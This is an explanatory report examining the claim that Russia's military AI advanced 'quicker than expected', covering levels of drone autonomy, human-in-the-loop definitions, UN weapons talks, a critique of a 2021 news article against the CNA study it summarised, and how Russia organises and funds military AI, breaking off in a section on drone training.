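# Russian military AI and the claim that Russia is advancing faster than expected

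## What counts as battlefield AI?

Battlefield AI is machine-learning software that armed forces use in combat, for example to recognise targets, steer drones or help commanders direct fire. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and has used such software in its war against Ukraine. In 2021, a news report described Russia as advancing "quicker than expected" in this field. It was reporting on a study that the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US federally funded research organisation, wrote for the Pentagon. The phrase "military AI" covers several technologies that have little in common, so readers need some vocabulary to judge the claim about Russia's progress.

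### Weapons, commanders and frontier models

Software on a weapon runs on a small computer inside a drone, missile or gun turret, with no connection to a data centre and sometimes none to its operator. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It describes a module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for about $50 to $100, made up of a camera, a small circuit board and software. The module fits on the front of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets for such boards, partly because a cheap chip cannot run anything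 larger and they have to retrain often.

Software for commanders is part of command and control, the people, procedures and software that commanders use to learn what is happening and direct their forces. Ukraine's Delta system takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day and shows enemy positions on a digital map that officers open on a phone or tablet. One of its feeds is Zvook, a network of microphones that costs about $500 a station. Zvook's software distinguishes cruise missiles from helicopters by sound, and a detection usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds. All of this software shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it, but does not carry out the attack itself.

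The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of its users. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* found that Russian military doctrine also gives AI a supporting role, in which it should process sensor data and offer forecasts and recommendations while formal authority stays with the commander.

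Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, "general-purpose" means able to do a wide range of tasks, unlike the software on a drone, which does one or two. An army can use frontier AI far from any battlefield. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and an officer who drafts a memo with it is not using battlefield AI. Other uses are closer to combat, such as the early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military that Vincent (2026) described in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Frontier and battlefield AI overlap, since a general-purpose model can run inside a commander's software.

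The distinction between frontier AI and narrow drone software matters a good deal in assessing Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) concludes that Russia is not competing in frontier AI but is making real progress with narrow software on drones. Ranking countries by their best chatbot would miss that progress. People who have watched a Russian drone chase a truck may also wrongly assume that Russia is strong in AI generally.

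### Autonomy, one function at a time

Autonomy is the degree to which a weapon navigates, finds, selects or attacks targets without a person directing it. A drone can do one of these things alone and leave the others to its pilot, so the word "autonomous" doesn't specify which tasks the drone does by itself. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" for what both armies commonly use.

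The plain FPV drone is at the bottom of the scale. Its pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, sometimes with a signal delay of two or three seconds. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that these missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent.

Navigation is a separate capability. Some Ukrainian long-range drones carry a computer that compares the camera view with stored satellite and terrain data to work out the drone's location without satellite positioning. Their routes may have more than 1,000 waypoints. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, flies only parts of its route by itself. Analysts pick the target in advance and write a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, and a person mostly steers the final approach. The Lyutyi flies more than 1,000 kilometres, but it has less autonomy at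 the moment of attack than some FPV drones that fly only a few kilometres.

The American-made Skydio X10D, which Ukrainian forces use mainly for reconnaissance, is an example of AI used for detection. Its software detects, classifies and tracks vehicles and other equipment in ordinary and infrared video, a process engineers call automatic target recognition. People decide what to do about what it finds. In Ukraine, the usual combat range of such software has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

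Terminal guidance steers a drone in the last part of its flight, after someone has chosen a target. With the Fourth Law module, the pilot spots a truck in a zoomed picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, one algorithm tracks it, and another flies the drone into it. Engineers have thus automated the attack before automating the choice of target, even though the choice comes first in flight.

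A drone that also chooses its target is at the top of the scale. It searches an area, selects something that resembles what its developers trained it to find, and strikes. CSIS judged in 2026 that Russia had "likely" used one such drone, the V2U, in combat. People interviewed by Euromaidan Press thought no army had yet combined all four functions in one working weapon. Activists at United Nations talks in November 2026 said armies had used such drones in a few instances but had not rolled them out widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

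A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, waits over an area and destroys itself when it attacks. Such weapons can fall at different points on this scale because the term doesn't specify who or what picks the target, and outsiders often cannot tell. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that Western experts questioned in 2024 how automated Russia's Lancet-3 was.

### The human in the loop, and a definition that states do not share

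A human is *in* the loop when a person must approve or direct each attack. A human is *on* the loop when a person supervises the weapon and can call off an attack. A human is *out of* the loop when the weapon attacks without a person approving the attack or being able to call it off.

Writers do not distinguish these very well. In its Ukraine study, CSIS calls Ukrainian practice human-in-the-loop because operators decide on each engagement and can override the machine. The same study also describes a drone that has locked on to its target and flown into jamming as proceeding "without a human in the loop". Both descriptions can be true of one FPV drone a few seconds apart. If the pilot chose a truck as the target, a person approved the attack, but after the radio link fails nobody can stop it, even if a civilian car pulls up alongside. The choice of target, more than control in the final seconds,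 separates this drone from one that finds and selects targets by itself.

Governments also lack a shared definition of "autonomous weapon". US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean only that a system has no crew. Anyone who takes these descriptions literally will overcount autonomous weapons.

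States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Much of the dispute has been over single verbs. In September 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and delegations argued at length over "identify", according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage". The added verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must now do all three unaided to be covered. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition and the means of ensuring human control as key points of disagreement, and doubted that the group would reach consensus.

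The group did reach a limited one in September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a report that includes what its chair called a "working characterization". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also said that if the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to attack, the characterization covers the system. On that reading, it covers a drone ordered to destroy any tank in a given valley, but not a drone that a pilot has locked on to one truck.

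Türkiye stated for the record that it considers the wording descriptive and that it creates no new legal obligations. Russia's delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, speaking in a preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The conference ended in November 2026 with two more years of talks planned and no commitment to binding rules, so states share a working description but have no binding definition.

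### Why jamming rewards autonomy

Electronic warfare means jamming or faking the radio and satellite signals that drones and troops depend on. A jammer broadcasts strong radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the real signal. An ordinary FPV drone then stops receiving its pilot's commands, and a drone that relies on satellite positioning can no longer determine its location.

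CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone's link to its pilot tends to fail on the final approach. If terminal guidance software can lock on from a kilometre away, the pilot can hand over control well outside the jammer's range and the drone can finish its approach without the link. Camera-based navigation similarly helps long-range drones withstand jamming as they cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

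Autonomous navigation appears to make drone strikes much more likely to succeed. CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80 percent with it and 10 to 20 percent without it, and says that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. These figures deserve some caution because they rest largely on interviews with soldiers and with companies that sell the equipment, and because a "success" means a hit within a reasonable radius, which may not destroy a tank. In its summary, CSIS says strikes are three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent but not 10. Even a threefold gain would give both armies good reason to want the technology.

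Jamming is one of several incentives for automation. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and a delay of two or three seconds can spoil an attack on a moving vehicle. Soldiers learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day, which is very useful to armies that are short of trained pilots.

However, a drone can also beat jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone receives its pilot's commands through a thin cable that it trails behind it, so a jammer can't block them. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers turned to these drones hoping to gain an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. A Russian drone's ability to fly through jamming is therefore weak evidence of Russian AI until someone has ruled out fibre-optic control.

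Autonomy also has weaknesses. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields, Russian crews put tyres and new paint on their aircraft to confuse image-matching software. A Ukrainian drone officer told the same outlet that in tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including tanks.

### Faster than whose expectation?

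"Faster than expected" compares what Russia can do with what somebody thought it would be able to do, but specifies neither. Testing the claim requires knowing which capability it refers to, who held the expectation, and when they held it.

Russian military AI can look advanced or backward depending on which capability is assessed. CSIS reports how the Russian military rates its own AI on the standard nine-level scale of technological readiness, where nine means proven in use. Software for images and sound is rated six to nine, while software for language is rated one to three. These self-assessments may be inflated, but a military intent on boasting would probably not have rated its language software so low.

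Whether Russia is advancing faster than expected also depends on whose forecast is used, and the claim can't be tested where nobody recorded one. Early assessments of Russia's performance in the war showed a rigid military that was doing badly with technology, and an analyst who started from there would find a self-guiding Russian drone startling. It would not have surprised two people closer to the work. Ukraine's former top commander, Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, predicted that Ukraine would have to win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027 at the latest. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability and would use it more widely within 18 months.

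Judgements in this field go out of date quickly. In early 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. By April 2026 it thought that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. Both statements may have been sound when CSIS made them. Judging the 2021 claim therefore requires comparing what Russia had in 2021 with forecasts from before that year, and drones that flew in 2026 are not evidence for or against it.

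## Where does the claim come from, and how did it fare in 2022?

The words "quicker than expected" come from the headline of *A warning to DoD* (Eversden, 2021), an article in C4ISRNET, an American trade publication on military technology. The article reported on a study of Russian AI that CNA wrote for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office then promoting AI across the Defense Department. Eight CNA analysts wrote the study, and Eversden quoted two of them, Jeffrey Edmonds and Samuel Bendett. The same two published a forecast three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and CNA's Russia team looked back on its work that September. The analysts' judgements can therefore be checked against the first months of the war.

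### When the article appeared

Listings give different dates for Eversden's article. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists it under 24 June 2021, which is almost certainly wrong. In the full text, which the sister publication Air Force Times also ran, Eversden wrote that CNA had released the study on "Monday", which was probably 24 May. Tucker, in Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021), listed under Sunday 23 May, told readers to expect the study on Monday. O'Connor, in Newsweek's *Russia Is Building an Army of Robot Weapons* (2021), listed under 24 May, also gave Monday as the publication day.

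CNA therefore released the study on Monday 24 May 2021. Eversden's article probably appeared that day or later that week, and "June" looks like a mistake for "May". The study's front matter is dated 12 May, while a Defense Department listing of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) gives 1 May as the original publication date.

### A year of reading Russian sources

For *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) spent a year mapping the organisations, laws, companies and universities involved in Russian AI. They published more than twenty fortnightly newsletters and based the final 258-page report on them. They used public Russian-language sources: legal documents, official statements, product information, professional military journals and conference proceedings. The chapter on government drew heavily on official documents,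 while the military chapter relied more on Russian news reports.

The team warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. They asked CNA's own specialists in AI and autonomy to help judge the technical significance of some reports, but told readers that the emphasis of their work was "not a technical review".

A study of this kind is good evidence of what Russian officers want from AI and which institutions are working on it, but much weaker evidence of what the technology can do. The team did not test whether a Russian drone could recognise a tank, and newspaper reports on new weapons often repeat what the ministry or the manufacturer has announced.

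### What the study found

The main military finding was that Russian strategists put a premium on "information dominance on the battlefield", which means using the data available there to protect their own forces while denying the enemy the same advantage. Edmonds and colleagues traced this interest to the Soviet military's difficulty seeing the battlefield despite its enormous firepower, and to the poor reconnaissance that hampered Russian forces again in their 2008 war with Georgia.

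Russia responded with a family of automated control systems, networks that pass data between sensors, commanders and weapons. In a June 2019 exercise in Crimea, one such network linked S-400 and Pantsir-S air defence systems with aircraft and Black Sea forces to repel a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles.

The study's assessment of the rest of Russian AI was much less favorable. State-owned companies led the field and depended on federal money, which some Russians feared was discouraging risk-taking. The country had too few trained specialists, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. Russia lagged behind larger players in surveys and international rankings, but it was improving. Its rank in AI publications rose from 21st to 16th between 2018 and 2019. Researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a leading Russian university, thought that China was investing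 350 times as much in AI as Russia.

Edmonds and colleagues concluded from this that Russia was not in a position to produce breakthroughs in AI but could follow closely behind the countries that did. They compared AI with the internet, which Russia had become a leader in using as a weapon despite playing no major part in the research behind it. They thought Russia had the potential to become "a global leader in AI-weaponization".

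In a footnote they credited this analogy to Gregory Allen, JAIC's chief of strategy and communications. The study's boldest forecast therefore relied on an argument from the office that had commissioned the study. The forecast could still be right, but JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, was hardly providing independent confirmation when he told a reporter that summer that the Russian military "seeks to be a leader in weaponizing AI technology".

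According to Tadjdeh (2021), in *Algorithmic Warfare*, Groen also said that CNA had identified more than 150 "AI-enabled military systems" at various stages of development. Edmonds and colleagues claimed less for the study's list, writing that they had "cast a wide net" and included any mention of AI or autonomy, even where a Russian report merely asserted that a system had "AI components".

The entries are mixed as a result. They include the Marker, a ground robot that Russian developers use as a test bed, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose level of autonomy the Russian government has not disclosed. A patrol ship is included because automation reduces its crew. One reconnaissance drone is listed without a name or manufacturer because the team could not find them. The list is a useful record of how freely Russian developers and journalists were applying the term AI to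 weapons, but it would badly overstate the number of weapons with working machine-learning software.

### The article against the study

Eversden's article is mostly a fair summary of the study, and it mentions the dependence on state money. But several of its statements differ from the study's.

| Subject | Edmonds and colleagues | Eversden |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's overall position | Lags behind larger players but "is making some improvement" | "more technologically advanced than the U.S. realized" |
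| AI that analyses world events | A Russian command centre "purportedly uses AI"; little is known about how its forecasting works | The government "is using" AI for this |
| Predicting the routes of attacking drones | The military "is developing" a system | The military "used" AI tools |
| Strike drones | Russia "lacked" a true one in Syria, but reported a test there with the Orion in April 2021 | Russia "lacks" a true one |
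| Fully autonomous weapons | Many Russians want to keep an operator involved; others consider full autonomy inevitable | The military sees an "inevitability", though debate continues |
| Putin on AI weapons | "faithful assistants" | "faithful servants" |

Two of these changes presented a plan or an unverified claim as an accomplished fact, which made Russia look more advanced than the evidence supported. The forecasting claim, for example, goes back to Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu, who said in 2019 that his ministry had a system that compared current military movements with those before past wars and acted as an "alarm clock". Edmonds and colleagues found little information on how the system learned from past conflicts, and noted that the Pentagon's research agency was still trying to build something with similar goals.

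The article's change of tense on strike drones had the opposite effect, making Russia seem weaker in this respect than CNA thought it was. CNA wrote that Russia had lacked a real strike drone during its campaign in Syria, then described newer armed models.

The difference between "assistants" and "servants" in Putin's remark matters less. Both words imply that a human is in charge, and both are translated from a speech Putin gave in Russian in December 2020, so Eversden may have used a different translation. A quotation from the study should still use "assistants".

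The largest difference concerns the headline. "Quicker than expected" describes Russia's pace, whereas Eversden opened by writing that Russia was more advanced than Americans had realised, which is a claim about its level. If the Pentagon had simply underrated Russia's starting point, Russia could have been further along than expected while progressing at the expected speed or more slowly.

Neither version appears among the study's main findings. The executive summary does not mention any earlier American estimate of Russian AI, and the accounts of control systems, air defence and robots do not measure Russian progress against one. In the closest passage, Edmonds and colleagues asked Western observers to take "a measured approach". They rejected both forecasts that Russia would be insignificant in AI and fears that it would suddenly gain a decisive advantage over the United States. They gave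 no names, dates or figures for either view.

CNA did correct one American underestimate with numbers, but it concerned overall military spending. Many people believed the United States outspent Russia on defence by ten to one. After allowing for lower Russian prices, CNA put the ratio closer to four to one.

The study does contain some of Russia's own forecasts that can be compared with results. The government's "Digital Economy" programme, which later included AI, spent only 53.6 percent of its budget in 2019. In July 2020 Putin postponed the deadline for Russia's national goals, including digital ones, from 2024 to 2030. By this measure Russia was advancing more slowly than expected, but these were mainly civilian plans, so we cannot infer from them how quickly the military was moving.

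At least one American view published before 2021 included figures. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, estimated that Russia was investing about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million) a year in AI, and called that paltry beside the billions that American and Chinese companies were spending. Someone who had last looked at the subject in 2018 might have been startled by a catalogue of 150 systems, but an estimate of spending cannot be compared directly with a list of weapons.

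Other publications ran different headlines about the same study. Newsweek's was about an army of robot weapons, and National Defense's was about a growing fleet of AI-enabled weapons. Defense One led with networks, reporting that Russia's control systems "might leave humans out of the loop". It quoted CNA on the ministry's hope that AI would one day find targets and distribute missile strikes unaided, but it too left out a qualification. In the sentence just before the quoted one, Edmonds and colleagues had written that human operators currently ran the system.

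### Why the authors thought a warning was due

The expectation in the headline probably came from the interviews. Bendett told Eversden that Russian forces were trying to be flexible "in ways that we don't give them credit for" and that they were a different military from the one that existed before modernisation began in 2009. Edmonds wanted the Pentagon to give up an "older mindset" in which the Russians simply pound their enemy with artillery and tanks. Edmonds thought they would still do that, but much more efficiently and with better integrated forces.

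Both were speaking as the Pentagon was turning its attention to China and the Indo-Pacific, and CNA's analysts did not want it to underestimate Russia. Bendett told Defense One that work on the control systems had accelerated since Russia intervened in Syria, and Edmonds saw the biggest improvements in how Russia linked up its forces for battles and campaigns. The study also argues that a country that is good at adopting other people's inventions can become dangerous without leading in research, so rankings of laboratories may understate the threat.

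This was a reasonable case for watching the Russian military closely, but it is less convincing as a case about AI because most of it concerns modernisation in general. Better radios, more reconnaissance drones and quicker staff officers make an army more integrated even without machine learning. It is also unclear whom "we" refers to. Some officials in Washington may well have underrated Russia, but neither analyst named an assessment that had turned out too low.

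CNA was more cautious in its own summary of the work. It emphasised the "significant challenges" in Russian education, training and technology. It told policymakers that Russia might not be a primary driver of AI innovation, but did give priority to investing in AI and using new developments.

### Syria, and a forecast three weeks before the invasion

By the start of 2022, Russia had massed troops opposite Ukraine. On 2 February, Edmonds and Bendett (2022) set out in *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* which uncrewed systems they expected Russia to use if it attacked. The paper, also written for JAIC, was based largely on Russia's use of such systems in earlier conflicts, above all in Syria.

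Russia had used drones in Syria on a large scale. Shoigu reported that they had flown 16,000 missions and 96,000 hours by October 2017. By July 2018 the ministry's totals had risen to more than 23,000 missions and 140,000 hours, an average of about six hours per mission. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said in late 2017 that Russian forces operated 60 to 70 drones a day.

These are official Russian figures, and they measure how much Russia flew. They contain no information about how much the drones did without a pilot. Nor did the drones do much of the killing. As AFPC's *The Rise of Russia’s Hi-Tech Military* pointed out, they made Russian strikes more precise, but crewed aircraft and artillery hit the majority of targets. (AFPC is the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank.)

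Ground robots had a more mixed record. Russian engineers rated the mine-clearing Uran-6 highly, although its operator had to stay fairly close to it. The armed Uran-9 did badly when Russia tested it in what the military called "near-combat conditions". It had problems with transport, communications and firing, and its operators did not know enough about its surroundings. The military said it had taken these faults into account when it modernised the vehicle, which it began to acquire in 2021.

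A Russian defence blog had described the Uran-9's problems in June 2018, but the 2021 study's discussion of Syria as a test bed for ground robots mentioned it only as a "Syria-tested" vehicle that was entering service. Both descriptions were accurate, but "Syria-tested" made the robot sound like a success, while its problems gave a reason to doubt that it would matter in Ukraine.

Edmonds and Bendett's forecast was specific enough to check. They expected drones to play a large role. Russia had more than 2,000, and the most common was the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone with a range of up to 120 kilometres. These drones would find targets for artillery and missiles in what the Russian military calls reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike complexes. The complexes are networks that connect whoever spots a target with whoever can shoot at it, which shortens the time between spotting and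 firing. The analysts also thought that newly armed versions of the Orlan-10 and the larger Forpost gave Russia a "significant ground attack capability" that its drone fleet had mostly lacked. They expected the Orion, a strike drone that Russia had only in small numbers, to play a limited part.

They expected little from ground robots, which might clear mines or put out fires. Underwater drones might map the seabed or look for mines near the Ukrainian coast.

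The title can mislead because the paper's table of "autonomous systems" includes ground robots that, according to the text, were all remote-controlled. The prediction that autonomous systems would be important was therefore about uncrewed vehicles. Edmonds and Bendett did not try to forecast how much AI these vehicles would contain or what it would do.

### The first months of the war

CNA's Russia team returned to the subject in September 2022 with a short review, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*. It consists of the analysts' reflections, and they said they did not intend it as a sourced document, so it is harder to check than the previous year's study.

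Its account of the fighting supports the February forecast on the importance of drones. Different kinds of reconnaissance drone allowed Russia to direct artillery and missiles "with some effectiveness". But Ukrainian defences destroyed a great many of these drones, which left gaps in what Russian forces could see.

The forecast did worse on armed drones. The war exposed what CNA called a "significant lack" of long-range combat drones, and Russia seemed to be turning to Iran for them. The armed Forposts and Orlans had not filled the gap. Both armies had also taken up small commercial quadcopters, such as the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI, to find targets and drop munitions. On the Russian side, volunteers delivered many of these drones and trained soldiers to fly them. Edmonds and Bendett had partly anticipated this. They had described how Syrian militants armed cheap quadcopters, and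 had noted that the Russian ministry was buying quadcopters for all its services, but their forecast focused on purpose-built military models.

They were right about ground robots. CNA's analysts found piecemeal use of mine-clearing robots and no combat robots in the field. Autonomous vehicles were also absent at sea.

The 2021 warning held up less well. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center found that conventional force and the lack of air superiority had defined the war up to that point. Russia had failed to use sensor fusion, the automatic combining of data from several sensors, operationally on its Su-57 fighter. For Russia, new technology had mainly prolonged the conflict, since both sides could now see the battlefield. Russian strategists had correctly judged that information would be crucial, but Russia did not dominate it as they had wanted. Edmonds's advice to stop thinking of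 the Russians as an army of artillery and tanks had come too early, at least for this phase of the war.

Some of the study's less quotable passages held up much better. In the opening chapter, Edmonds and colleagues had written that Russia was good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production, because one supplier of an essential component could delay everything else. Russia's army fits that description closely, since it had shown off many drone designs and then had to look for combat drones in Iran. CNAS (2024) drew a similar lesson from the war, that there is often a significant gap between what Russia says its military can do and what it can do in practice.

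### Looking for AI and finding none

Before the war, Russia had put great emphasis on AI for decision-making and data analysis. In its September review, after nearly seven months of fighting, CNA reported that its search of open sources had not identified any Russian military use of AI or machine learning in Ukraine.

The analysts added that such use is hard to detect, because AI usually gives no visual sign of its presence. A photograph can show that a new missile launcher exists, but not whether a drone has software that recognises vehicles or whether a headquarters uses AI to sort its intelligence. In April, a commentary from CNAS (2022) had already noted that Russian media were discussing AI in the war very little. It did not take this as proof that Russia was not using AI, given that Ukraine was using it to analyse data.

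In 2021, the same team had used open sources to list more than 150 Russian systems with some connection to AI or autonomy in peacetime, yet in 2022 it found no AI at all in a major war. Russian capability can hardly have changed that much in sixteen months, so the difference probably came from the sources. In peacetime, ministries and manufacturers advertise their projects at exhibitions and in the press, and a broad search counts them all. In a war, the useful evidence is what soldiers actually operate, which armies try to hide. The 2021 list therefore probably overstated how much working AI Russia had, and the 2022 result may have understated it.

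CNA's analysts ended their review by calling the outlook for progress in AI and autonomy in Russia "bleak". Sanctions had made it difficult to replace ordinary office computers, let alone introduce AI. Technology workers were leaving the country in large numbers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Samsung had withdrawn from their Russian partnerships, and even the Chinese company Huawei had pulled back for fear of American penalties.

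### How the forecasts held up later

The warning that AI is hard to see turned out to be well founded. CSIS later judged that the V2U drone was fully autonomous, but a survey of the Russian press or a photograph of the drone in flight could not have settled this. CSIS relied on Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted drones, which had a computer powerful enough to run AI software but no communication parts through which an operator could control them.

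CNA's "bleak" verdict on "AI and autonomy-related progress" has aged well as a judgement on Russia's ability to develop its own AI, but less well on autonomy. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Sokolov thought that Russian-made AI was still years behind Western advances when Putin announced a new headquarters for it in November 2025. Sokolov also found, however, that Russia was fielding weapons with AI despite this lag. With the help of smuggled components, it was learning to apply simple automation to its weapons on an industrial scale. Good research needs scientists and foreign partners, which matter much less for making a cheap drone's guidance module.

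The review already contained evidence for a less gloomy view. It predicted that commercial drones would have a lasting effect on how the Russian military trains and fights, and said that Russian companies might find willing partners in China. It also said that Russia had strong incentives to develop substitutes for foreign technology quickly. It gave these points less weight than the sanctions and the emigration, which were much easier to observe in the autumn of 2022.

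The 2021 study's verdict on serial production needs a similar correction. It described Russia well in 2022, but it no longer fits the mass-produced tactical automation in Sokolov's account. The 2021 forecast by Edmonds and colleagues that has held up best is that Russia would make no breakthroughs in AI and would profit from other countries' advances. CSIS found something similar in its later work on command and control, where Russia was making up for its weakness in language software by adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from developers in the United States, China and Europe. The forecast describes Russia as a follower, which was not apparent from Eversden's headline.

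## How does Russia organise and fund military AI?

AI reaches Russian forces by two routes. In the first, the president sets goals, and ministries and state companies turn them into programmes. In the second, volunteers build drones in garages, soldiers test them at the front, and the state pays to mass-produce the ones that work. Nearly all the published strategies and budget figures concern the first route, but volunteers working in a garage developed one of Russia's most heavily used AI-equipped drones.

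### Orders from above

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 and updated it in February 2024. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, Zysk's 2023 study of Russian defence AI, found that Sberbank, the country's largest state-owned bank, was instrumental in drafting the original version. Most of its goals concern industry, research, education and computing, and the armed forces stand to gain from AI developed in the civilian economy.

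The Defence Ministry's own plans are mostly secret. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that the government made AI a priority of the state armaments programme in 2021 and that the ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. The armaments programme, a long-term plan for buying and modernising weapons, is classified, and the AI concept appears to be as well, so outsiders know very little about what either document requires.

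The ministry also has a department for AI. Zysk dates it to 2021, while Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy* gives August 2022. The ministry may have decided to create the department in 2021 and announced it in 2022. The department's head, Vasilii Yelistratov, wanted it to keep a database of useful AI technologies and recommend some of them to the defence sector. Projects that pass its examination go to ERA, a military technology park that opened in 2018, for testing.

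An older body, the Main Directorate of Innovative Development, coordinates military research across more than 1,200 companies, universities and other organisations. Zysk reports that by September 2022 it had overseen more than 500 projects, 222 of which were due for completion that year. Eurasia Daily Monitor gives the same numbers for AI projects alone, and for 2023. Zysk's version is more plausible, since the directorate handles all kinds of new military technology and one of the articles that Eurasia Daily Monitor cites dates from September 2022. Anyone who credits Russia with 500 military AI projects is therefore probably overcounting, as some readers of CNA's list of 150 systems did.

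In November 2025 Putin called for a national AI headquarters that would stand above the ministries and push AI into every region and major industry. According to CSIS, he argued that the existing working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to do this. A presidential decree of 26 February 2026 created a commission on AI under the president. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB (the domestic security service), senior economic officials and representatives of companies such as the internet firm Yandex. Its tasks range from Russian language models to electronic components and the power supply for data centres.

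The drones and training centres described below are older than both bodies, so neither body is responsible for what Russia has used at the front so far. The commission may matter later, since it puts the people who build data centres and the people who want to use them for defence in one small group. Putin has also said that defence must rely exclusively on Russian AI, which will be hard because Russian developers now use foreign chips and open-weight models. A draft law published in March 2026 would regulate AI from September 2027, but it exempts defence and security.

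### How the Molniya left the garage

The Molniya ("Lightning") is a small fixed-wing attack drone made of foam, plywood and commercial electronics. It began in what Russians call the "people's VPK" (military-industrial complex), a loose community of engineers and volunteers who work for the war effort outside the official defence industry. Small teams designed and assembled it in garages, without a contract or a state design bureau, and changed it as soldiers reported problems. They wanted a cheap substitute for loitering munitions such as the Lancet, made of parts that sanctions could not easily cut off.

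Reports of Molniya drones in combat first appeared in May 2024. The early version carried a few kilograms of explosive for 30 to 40 kilometres and reportedly cost about $300, compared with a common estimate of $50,000 for a Lancet. Hundreds of similar garage projects stayed small, but the Molniya received government money to expand production, and the company Sudoplatov took over serial production. CSIS bases this part of the history on Russian military bloggers, so it is unclear how much the state paid.

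Later versions include the Molniya-2, which has two engines and a range of up to 80 kilometres. The Molniya-2R costs around $5,000 and does reconnaissance, reportedly through a Starlink satellite connection. All the mass-produced versions now have simple machine-vision guidance for the final approach.

By the summer of 2025, Russian planners were issuing Molniya drones much like ammunition. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 kilometres of front, had a daily allotment of 560 attack drones for strikes on supply routes, including 89 Molniyas. Another unit later used Molniyas to lay mines.

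The arrangement suits the Defence Ministry because volunteers pay for the failures. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said that he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". His satisfaction is easy to understand, given that Kronshtadt, a favoured maker of large drones, was reportedly close to bankruptcy by August 2025. However, the Molniya can't show how often garage development works, because analysts picked it out after it had succeeded and nobody has published a count of the garage designs that soldiers tried and threw away.

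Garage production also suffers from poor quality. *“Sovereign” Means Military*, a March 2025 article on T-invariant, a news site about Russian science, reported that up to a third of the drones in large shipments failed to take off or crashed immediately. It gave this as a key reason the ministry decided to take control of the volunteers' work.

### Drone schools, Rubicon and a new branch

Volunteers also filled a gap in training soldiers to use what the workshops make. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel in 2022 with a few drone engineers and a training course. It grew into a network with centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people. Its courses usually last two to three months, whereas some contract soldiers get three weeks of training in total before going to the front.

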